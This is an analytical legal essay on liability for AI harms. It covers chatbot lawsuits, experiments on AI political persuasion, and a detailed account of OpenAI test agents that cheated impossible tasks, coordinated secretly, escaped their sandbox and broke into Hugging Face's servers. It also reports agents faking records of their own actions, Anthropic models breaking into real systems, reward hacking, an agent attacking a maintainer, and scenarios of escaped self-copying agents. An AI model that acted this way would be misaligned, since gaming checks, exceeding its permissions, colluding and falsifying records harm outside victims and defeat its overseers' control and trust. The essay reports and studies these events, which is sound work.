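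The company also argued that it sold a service, not a product. Earlier claimants had lost cases that blamed killings on the ideas in video games and films. The judge therefore separated the mother's complaints about content, which were the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design, which were that the app did not check ages, its characters imitated human mannerisms and users had no way to exclude indecent material. She ruled that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

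*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the judge's treatment of the First Amendment cursory. Law professor Eric Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give claimants false hope. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court will review the ruling, and it does not bind other judges. The same First Amendment dispute has already returned in the lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. One victim's widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

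The main ongoing case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine's parents sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. They allege that ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old son to kill himself. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The main difficulty will be proving causation, which both sides will argue from the same chat history.

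In February 2026 a California judge grouped *Raine* with eleven similar cases. By July there were about two dozen cases, lawyers expected 50 or more, and the judge was still planning how the litigation would proceed (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

State governments have found a way to sue AI companies without first settling whether a chatbot's words are a product or protected speech. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states also accuse the company of making its models flatter users and mimic emotion to build dependency. A state that sues over a company's advertising doesn't have to prove that a chatbot's words are a product, and false advertising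 has little constitutional protection.

Harm from chatbot conversations is hard to address under current law because courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech or who is legally responsible for them. The injured person or grieving family does have a company to sue and usually a full record of the conversation. An appeal court could settle who is responsible, and legislatures can require age checks and crisis measures in the meantime.

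### How well chatbots persuade

*Garcia* distinguished an app's design from the ideas it expresses. Political persuasion works through ideas, so the ruling would give little help to someone who objected to a chatbot's politics. How much this gap in legal protection matters depends on how persuasive chatbots are.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. When the model argued for the statement, agreement was about nine points higher on average than in a control group. Conversation was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and over a third of the effect remained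 a month later.

Chatbots persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, a larger gain than from any psychological technique tested. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The popular fear that AI will sway voters by targeting each person's weaknesses therefore has little support so far.

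The extra claims were often wrong. When told to persuade with information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model that researchers explicitly told to make things up became no more persuasive.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments that randomly assigned people to chatbots supporting one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections. Among about 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten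 points. About a third of the shift lasted for weeks, according to the psychology news site PsyPost.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Coaching them with the AI's own answers barely helped. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters vanished when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, which suggests that it wins by producing more text. The AI also raised more money. Out of a £1 bonus, people it tried to persuade gave Save the Children about 21 pence more than a control group did, while professional fundraisers achieved an increase of about 7 pence.

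When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

### From conversations to elections

People in these experiments were paid to discuss politics, and in the *Nature* study they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns. The result of an election depends on three quantities:

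change in vote = share of voters reached × change per voter reached × share of the effect that lasts until polling day

Survey experiments measure the second and sometimes the third. They fix the first at 100%.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) also tried to measure the first. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks such as planning trips and looking up facts. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

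One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, which moved it by 0.034. In a hypothetical referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month, an open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Covert persuasion would have shifted it by about 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

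The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. This scarcity was only part of the explanation. A passing remark is also much less persuasive than a long argument, and people with more openings for the subject heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few but were no more persuaded.

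If 5% of voters had one open conversation that shifted their votes by 21 points, and a seventh of the effect lasted, the result would move by 0.15 points. That would have changed the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where the margin was 537 votes out of almost six million, but few elections are that close. Covert persuasion has a smaller effect on each person, but a company could apply it to everyone who uses its chatbot. If half the voters used it, and the 1-point estimate were correct, the result would move by half a point. Velez and colleagues would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election, where more people have already made up their minds.

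The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer some evidence on how often voters brought up politics themselves. Velez and colleagues estimate that about 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the midterms. They also cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, users asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

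Those shares make the exposure look smaller than it was. The participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so a rate of 0.7% would mean about one midterm conversation for every two people over eight weeks. Both counts also stopped at least a month before polling day, when interest was probably still rising. The counts don't show whether any votes changed, and researchers have no midterms without chatbots to compare the result with.

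### Persuasion without a lie

The hardest case for the law is a company that persuades people with true statements. Suppose a company whose chatbot has 100 million users wants lower taxes. It instructs the chatbot to mention accurate facts that favour lower taxes whenever a conversation touches on the economy, and to tailor the examples to each user's job and family. The chatbot never lies or threatens anyone.

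The company is a legal person and acted on purpose, but it did nothing that American law forbids. The First Amendment gives truthful political speech its strongest protection, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Supreme Court extended that protection to companies' independent spending on elections. Barrett's distinction would also help the company, because a firm's claim to free speech gets stronger the more deliberately it steers its chatbot. A firm that merely lets a chatbot talk may not have expressed anything, but one that tells it to argue for lower taxes has plainly chosen a message.

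It also could not be sued for the effect on any one voter. Suppose 30 people in 100 would have supported a tax cut anyway, and an open conversation with the chatbot raises the number to 51. The chance that the chatbot changed a particular supporter's mind is then about 21 in 51, or 41%, which is too low to prove causation in a civil case. With a 1-point effect, the chance is about 3%. The supporter also has no injury, since he received accurate information and voted as he wished. The losing candidate had no right to his vote, and courts don't hear complaints from citizens who say only that public debate has become worse.

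Laws against false claims would hardly weaken such a campaign. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a company loses little persuasive power by telling the truth. It can also choose which truths to tell. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Fraud law generally punishes an omission only if the speaker had a duty to disclose.

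The law can address the company's secrecy more easily than its arguments. If the company tells customers that its chatbot is politically neutral when it isn't, a state can already sue it for deception. If it makes no such claim, a legislature could require it to disclose political instructions, much as campaign law requires advertisers to identify themselves, a type of rule that *Citizens United* upheld. Outsiders could help enforce the duty by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change, as Velez and colleagues recommend.

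The contents of the disclosure would matter. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. Telling users that a chatbot has instructions to favour tax cuts would therefore probably reduce its influence more than telling them it is a machine.

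Users may notice covert persuasion even without being told about it. In the basic income experiment, users exposed to it were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. That would give a company some commercial reason for restraint, but not a strong one, because these users kept using and trusting the chatbot about as much as everyone else. Covert persuasion is hard to address under existing law, but a disclosure rule would fix much of the problem.

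### What European law requires

European law is stricter about manipulation. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A regulator must also show that the system's aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

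A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely. This ban would suit a case like *Garcia* well, because a regulator could rely on the boy's age and would not have to decide whether the chatbot was a product.

Neither ban covers the tax campaign. Accurate facts seem to improve people's ability to make informed decisions, unless they are selected so one-sidedly that they mislead. The secret instruction might count as a manipulative technique, but the regulator would still have to treat a vote for lower taxes as a significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide.

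The Act treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which triggers duties such as risk management and human oversight. A general-purpose chatbot is mostly intended for other things, so its owner could argue that the category doesn't apply.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation before they release a model and to reduce that risk to a level they can justify. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. The definition includes persuasion and personal targeting as well as deception. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the code is one way to comply.

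The code regulates in advance and requires no proof of a lie, a victim or a changed vote, so it covers truthful campaigns better than any lawsuit could. Its weak point is measurement. A developer can test how much its model persuades people in a conversation, but the danger also depends on how often such conversations happen, which the developer learns only after release. Model refusals offer little protection. In an experiment with 12,988 participants, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the chatbots never refused to argue for the assigned policy.

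### Advertising, propaganda and the press

Sceptics have heard warnings about irresistible persuasion before. In 1957 a market researcher, James Vicary, said he had increased popcorn sales by flashing invisible messages on a cinema screen. The claim alarmed the public and led to bans on subliminal advertising, but he later admitted that he had hardly any data. Careful measurements of political persuasion have mostly found small effects. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 field experiments that found American campaign contact had minimal effects in general elections, and another of 59 experiments that found political advertisements had small effects. They add that persuasion has long had larger effects in experiments than in real life.

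Small effects can matter when one owner reaches a large audience. Economists estimated that Fox News's arrival in American towns raised the Republican vote share in 2000 by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. That is close to the half-point in the example of covert persuasion, although the Fox estimate is based on real votes. The channel's owner broke no law by having a point of view, and Democratic voters could not have sued over it.

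The United States once restricted broadcasters' power to persuade. From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission's "fairness doctrine" required them to present opposing views on controversial issues. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1969, largely because broadcast frequencies were scarce. Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, it struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print candidates' replies to criticism, even though many cities had only one paper. Chatbots need no broadcasting licence, and anyone can publish an open-weight model, so a court would probably treat them more like newspapers and strike down a fairness doctrine for them.

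Open, accurate persuasion by AI is therefore an amplified risk, even though ordinary legal change can do little about it in the United States. The obstacle is the Constitution, which protected newspaper owners in the same way, rather than anything particular to AI. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can argue with millions of people at once, and because each user sees only one conversation, they can't easily tell what it is saying to everyone else. Someone who distrusts a newspaper can at least compare it with a rival.

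The effects found so far are small largely because people rarely discuss politics with chatbots. If voters got most of their political news from chatbots, the owners of a few popular ones could have more influence over elections than any newspaper owner ever had, and American law would leave them largely free to use it.

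## AI agents that cause harm nobody intended

In the tax campaign, a company decided what its chatbot should argue, but AI agents can also cause harm that nobody intended. The best-documented example is from July 2026, when hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, although no person had told them to.

Most of what outsiders know about it comes from two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI itself and the other by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), pieces together what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning.

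### How the break-in happened

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. Each agent had to break into practice software and bring back hidden data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

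Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents that received one looked for a way to cheat. They found they could leave notes for one another in a shared service meant for downloading software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and some became coordinators. One coordinator handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active.

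The agents worked out the hidden data within hours, but they expected the automatic marking system to check how they had obtained it. They wanted to learn how the marking worked, and guessed that they might find out from files on Hugging Face. After finding a way onto the internet, they collected login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its system and copied four private code repositories. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone.

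The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not learn that the attackers were probably its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about other activity on its network. Five days later it stopped running the research model altogether.

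Wijk and colleagues' numbers are approximate. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse them. They could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say the removals left out nothing important, except where they note otherwise. OpenAI admits the broad course of events.

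### What OpenAI knew

Most of the six questions have easy answers here. OpenAI is a legal person. It built the agents, set their task and ran them on its own computers. The law forbids breaking into someone else's system. Hugging Face suffered an obvious injury, and causation is unusually simple to prove because OpenAI has published a detailed account of what its agents did. The third question, about state of mind, is the difficult one.

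On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The suit relies on California's computer crime statute, which applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the claim in detail. The word "knowingly" is a problem for LASST because nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that the agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

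LASST offers two ways around this. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, it alleges that the agents themselves knowingly accessed the computers, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

One agent described the plan in its reasoning as "clearly infrastructure hacking". If a human employee had written that, a court would normally treat the employer as knowing it too. A court would have to extend that rule to cover software. Gervais and Nay propose a similar extension of employers' liability for wrongs their employees commit.

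OpenAI could also argue that the agents were not working for it. The law doesn't attribute an employee's knowledge to his employer if he is cheating that employer purely for his own benefit, and these agents were trying to cheat OpenAI's test. LASST has the good reply that the agents were pursuing a passing score because OpenAI had set them that goal. They therefore resemble a salesman who bribes a customer to meet his quota, and employers usually have to pay for that sort of misconduct.

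California's ban on blaming the machine stops OpenAI from pleading that the agents acted on their own, but LASST still has to prove knowledge.

The second claim, that people at OpenAI knew or were wilfully blind, depends on what happened in the two months before the attack. In May, agents in training runs found ways to reach the internet without permission. Some used strangers' exposed Hugging Face credentials, though OpenAI has found no link with the July attack. One team noticed some of this activity at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using a message board and moving through the internal network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

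On 5 July, after the shared download service crashed, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The company took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

These events make foreseeability easy to prove, because by 7 July OpenAI could foresee this general kind of harm: agents whose tasks are blocked break out of the test environment and misuse other people's accounts. A negligence claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI would therefore look strong. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

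Knowledge is harder to prove. On 7 July some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents had broken out before, but that doesn't mean they knew agents were about to enter Hugging Face. Wilful blindness usually requires more than a bad decision about an alarm. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. The staff who investigated the June alarm learned a good deal but misjudged how serious it was, which looks more like carelessness.

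The knowledge was also scattered through the company. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board in early July, although other employees had already seen one. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. That would help LASST, but OpenAI's employees together may have known only about earlier break-outs.

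A long enough record of accidents might seem to solve this problem. Suppose that one test run in 1,000 ends with agents breaking into an outside system, and that a company plans 5,000 runs. The chance of at least one break-in is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

The company then knows that a break-in will almost certainly happen, but not when or to whom. Courts are usually reluctant to treat this as knowledge of the eventual harm. The builder of a very large dam may be almost certain that some worker will die, yet nobody calls him a murderer if he took proper care. If he took too little care, the statistics could prove that he was reckless.

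More incidents can strengthen a case that a company was negligent or reckless without proving that it knowingly entered a particular computer. California's legislature could fix this by adding "recklessly" to the statute.

### Suing when the victim does not

The statute lets a computer's owner sue for losses caused by a break-in, but Hugging Face has not sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for this. One plausible reason is that Hugging Face hosts the work of AI developers and may not want to sue one of the largest.

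LASST did not own the computers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge a business for breaking other laws. Anyone could once bring such a case. After some lawyers used the law to extract settlements from small businesses, California voters in 2004 required private claimants to have lost money or property. LASST therefore had to allege an injury of its own, and it says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the incident.

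The argument has some precedent. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna on similar grounds, because the association had spent staff time responding to an Aetna policy that it considered harmful to doctors and patients. The court required that this time be separate from work on the lawsuit. LASST's position is somewhat weaker, since OpenAI can argue that briefing people about a technological accident is part of the normal work of a group concerned with dangerous technology.

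In its unfair competition claim, LASST also argues that making outsiders bear the cost of OpenAI's unsafe decisions is itself an unfair business practice. A court could accept that argument even if LASST fails to prove that anyone knowingly entered Hugging Face's computers.

LASST asks the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. It does not seek damages. That order alone might do little, because OpenAI could obey it and still have the same accident again. LASST also requests an order against unfair practices that threaten serious harm, which would be more useful because a judge could use it to require better containment. OpenAI has called the lawsuit "completely without merit".

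### California's lawsuit

The state can sue without having been injured itself. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community relies on, such as a road or a river. California alleges that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone with an internet-connected computer.

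This claim avoids most of the difficulty with the word "knowingly". In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held companies liable for lead paint in houses because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was hazardous. The plaintiffs did not have to prove the companies knew which children it would poison. California could similarly argue that OpenAI knew agents with strong hacking skills were dangerous. The state points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

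The state may find it harder to show that the public as a whole was affected, because a break-in at one company is normally a private wrong. It therefore cites other incidents. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several, including activity at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and data taken from Australian government websites. Agents also reached other organisations' employee records, which included names, birth dates and addresses.

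OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Any incidents it knew about before July help to show that it should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. Those it discovered later cannot show what anyone knew in July, but they support a court order about future tests and make it much harder for OpenAI to call another break-in a surprise.

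Nearly all the evidence is on OpenAI's own computers, and California complains that the company has refused to give details of all the incidents and has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. The agents may also have falsified some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. The fakes they found were small trials, but they could not rule out having missed more convincing ones.

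In its unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it ran its tests. It wants an injunction, the return of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total $1.75 million if the court counted each of the 700 agents as a violation, or $200,000 if it counted each of 80 incidents. Either sum would be small for OpenAI. Fines for false statements to the public can add up to far more, so the largest fine might be for what OpenAI's staff wrote rather than for the break-in. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted deceptive communications individually.

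According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI companies had recognised. This is a poor legal defence, though it might be a fair complaint about the attorney general's priorities. Common practice in an industry doesn't settle what counts as reasonable care, as the case of the tugboats without radios shows. And if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly argue that it was unforeseeable.

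Both lawsuits are at an early stage, and the press has reported no ruling on whether either can proceed. What the companies do may matter more than the first rulings, because OpenAI has already promised better isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of agents' reasoning.

### Anthropic's reckless models

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

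In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. The four cases in the assessment do not include an incident that UK government testers reported.

Anthropic called its models "reckless", which is not an admission that the company was reckless in the legal sense. Although neither company's staff wanted a break-in, the difference between Anthropic's models and OpenAI's agents would matter if courts adopted LASST's first theory and attributed a model's state of mind to its owner. A human security tester who sincerely believes he is attacking a replica does not knowingly break into a real computer. Anthropic could therefore rely on its models having made the same mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had recognised that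 they were doing wrong.

If courts attributed a model's state of mind to its developer, the developer could also improve its legal position by telling every model that nothing it did was real, even though a model that believed this might behave worse. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard avoids this problem because the court would judge the people who set up the tests. The court would ask whether a careful company would have checked the internet connection in Anthropic's case, and whether it would have resumed testing on 7 July in OpenAI's.

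Concealment raises a similar problem. If a burglar wipes the security footage, a jury can infer that he knew he was doing wrong. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw, OpenAI's agents faked records only to fool the automatic marking, never people. The faking is therefore weak evidence of guilt, but it should still worry OpenAI, which uses the same kinds of record to find out what its agents have done.

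Unintended harm by agents that a company still runs is therefore a strained risk. A claim under the computer crime statute may fail because the statute requires knowledge, but negligence, unfair competition and public nuisance do not require it in the same form, and a legislature can amend the statute. The company is also a defendant that can respond to a legal threat. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped running the model within a week.

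### When nobody can stop the agents

The agents at OpenAI depended on the company's computers for every step of their reasoning, so OpenAI could stop them. An agent would be harder to stop if it copied its model to servers it had rented under false names, paid the bills with money it earned online, and made further copies. The same would be true if someone started an agent running on an open-weight model and died without leaving anyone the passwords. Nothing like this happened at Hugging Face, but agents that can find strangers' credentials and use other people's servers as staging posts already have some of the necessary skills.

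Harm-based law provides few ways to punish or restrain such an agent. A court could seize the agent's money, which would hinder the agent if it needed the money to pay for servers, but would deter it only if it could foresee the loss and changed its plans to avoid it. The agent can't be imprisoned because it has no body, and it would obey an injunction only if it was already inclined to. Destroying one copy might achieve nothing if other copies pursue the same goal.

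The July incident offers slight evidence on this last point. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own scores, because the results would help the other agents cheat. Agents whose time was running out were special targets for recruitment. Threatening an individual agent would not have deterred these volunteers, although losing a test score is a much smaller sacrifice than being deleted, if an agent cares about deletion at all.

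The state could still punish the people responsible for releasing the agent. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly, but a design mistake made it copy itself far too often, and it disabled thousands of machines before he could stop it. A court convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. He received probation, community service and a fine.

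Morris's case shows that harm from a program nobody controls is not new. The court could convict Morris because he had intended to enter other people's computers. A developer whose agent escaped despite the developer's precautions would have no such intention, but might still be liable for negligence or, if the legislature chose, without fault. A sentence or damages would come after the event and would not stop the program. Programmers stopped Morris's worm within days by working out how it spread and closing the security gaps it used. They could do this so quickly because the worm had only the few methods Morris had given it, whereas a capable AI agent could look for new ones.

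Courts can also give orders to the owners of the computers an agent runs on. In 2011 Microsoft obtained an order against Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent billions of spam emails, and US marshals helped seize the servers that controlled it. A judge could likewise order a cloud company to shut down the machines running an escaped agent. The agent's lack of legal personality wouldn't matter, because the order would bind the company, which is a legal person.

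This works if investigators can find the copies, a court has power over the owners, and the shutdowns are fast enough. Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies and doubles that number every ten days, and that tracing a copy, getting an order and carrying it out takes thirty days. By the time the first 1,000 copies are gone, there are about 7,000 others. Investigators would have to trace copies much faster, or cloud companies would have to notice suspicious customers without waiting for a judge. Some copies might also be in countries whose courts refuse to help.

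An agent that outpaced such efforts would be a new risk under the three verdicts. It could keep operating and adapting without a human operator, so sanctions would have no operator to influence. Ordinary legal changes, such as accepting recklessness in place of intention, would not affect what the agent did. Liability would still give developers a reason to prevent another escape, but that would be of little use if the first one permanently removed human control over the future.

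### Law-following AI

An agent that the threat of punishment cannot influence might still obey the law because its developers built it to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties of their own. It argues that developers should design agents used in high-stakes settings, such as government work, to comply with a broad set of laws, including the core of criminal and constitutional law. Such an agent would serve its user loyally within those limits and refuse illegal orders.

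Earlier scholars imagined translating a few rules into computer code, as a car's software might enforce a speed limit. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI models can read a statute and reason about what it requires. They compare giving AI agents legal duties to the invention of corporate personhood, which let the law impose duties on companies. An agent could have duties without having a person's rights.

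The proposal would fill a gap in the claims against OpenAI. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees applies only when an employee has committed a wrong, and an AI system cannot currently commit one because it owes no duties. If the agents had owed a duty not to enter other people's computers, a court could find that they broke it and then consider whether OpenAI should pay. This would be an ordinary legal change, and it would work whether or not the agents were obedient, because the company would bear the consequences.

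A rule prevents harm, however, only if the agents obey it. The agents in July recognised that the attack was wrong, but they took part because they thought the information would be useful and because they were inclined to help one another. Writing the rule into a statute would have told them more clearly what they already understood.

Obedience also has to be extremely reliable when a company runs so many agents. OpenAI's experiments that July launched tens of thousands of them. If 20,000 agents each had a 99.9% chance of obeying the law throughout a test, about 20 would still break it. That calculation is optimistic because it treats the agents' decisions as independent, and an agent that behaves well alone might not do so among a thousand others that are breaking the rules. In July, one agent found working credentials and posted them for the rest, and hundreds of others changed what they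 were doing to join the attack once it looked promising.

Testing could reveal some of these failures before release. But a test proves little if the agent can recognise it and behave well until it ends, and developers have to be able to trust the records. The law is also often vague. An agent might have to decide whether reading a badly protected web page counts as unauthorised access, which judges have disagreed about, and whose law applies when the page is on a server abroad. An agent that refused whenever it was in doubt would be safe but not very useful.

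O'Keefe and colleagues present their article as the start of a research programme, not as a solution to these problems. The idea can be valuable even if agents obey imperfectly. An agent that refuses 99% of illegal orders gives a criminal far less help than one that refuses none. Companies can also correct an agent's mistakes while they still run it.

The proposal is weakest against agents that nobody controls, because the agents that escape will mostly be the ones whose training to obey the law failed. An agent that had truly learned to obey would be unlikely to steal its own weights or rent servers under a false name. It would also follow the law without enforcement, and would shut itself down if the law required it, but nobody could rely on most escaped agents to do the same.

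In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggest letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for injuries. The systems would then have something to lose, which would give them a reason to cooperate with people, much as trade gives rival countries a reason to keep the peace. They would also have property that a fine could take. But this depends on people being able to collect the fine, and on the agent having goals that money or trade can serve over a long period. OpenAI's agents had a short-term goal, which was to pass a test that would soon be over.

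## Dangers that arise in development, before anyone uses the system

OpenAI had not released one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in. The tendencies that make such a model dangerous can form even earlier, during training. Developers shape a model's goals through training rather than writing them line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to do more of whatever scored well.

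Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty programs and awards it a point whenever an automatic check passes. In one attempt, the model earns the point by altering the check instead of repairing the program. Training then makes the model more likely to do this again, while the company sees only a rising score. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model could similarly learn to hide its cheating if it loses points only when somebody notices.

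Harm-based law hardly applies at this stage. The company is a legal person, but training a model is lawful, and the company does not know what the model has learned. Nobody has been injured, so there is no loss to compensate or causal link to prove. Conduct-based rules don't apply either, because the model has so far acquired only a tendency to commit the acts they forbid.

In a case that Anthropic (2026) describes, the law began to apply only after an AI agent had acted. The agent offered some code to matplotlib, a software library, and one of the library's maintainers rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. He could at least consider suing somebody for defamation once the attack was online, but he had no claim against anyone the day before, even though the underlying model presumably had the same tendency then.

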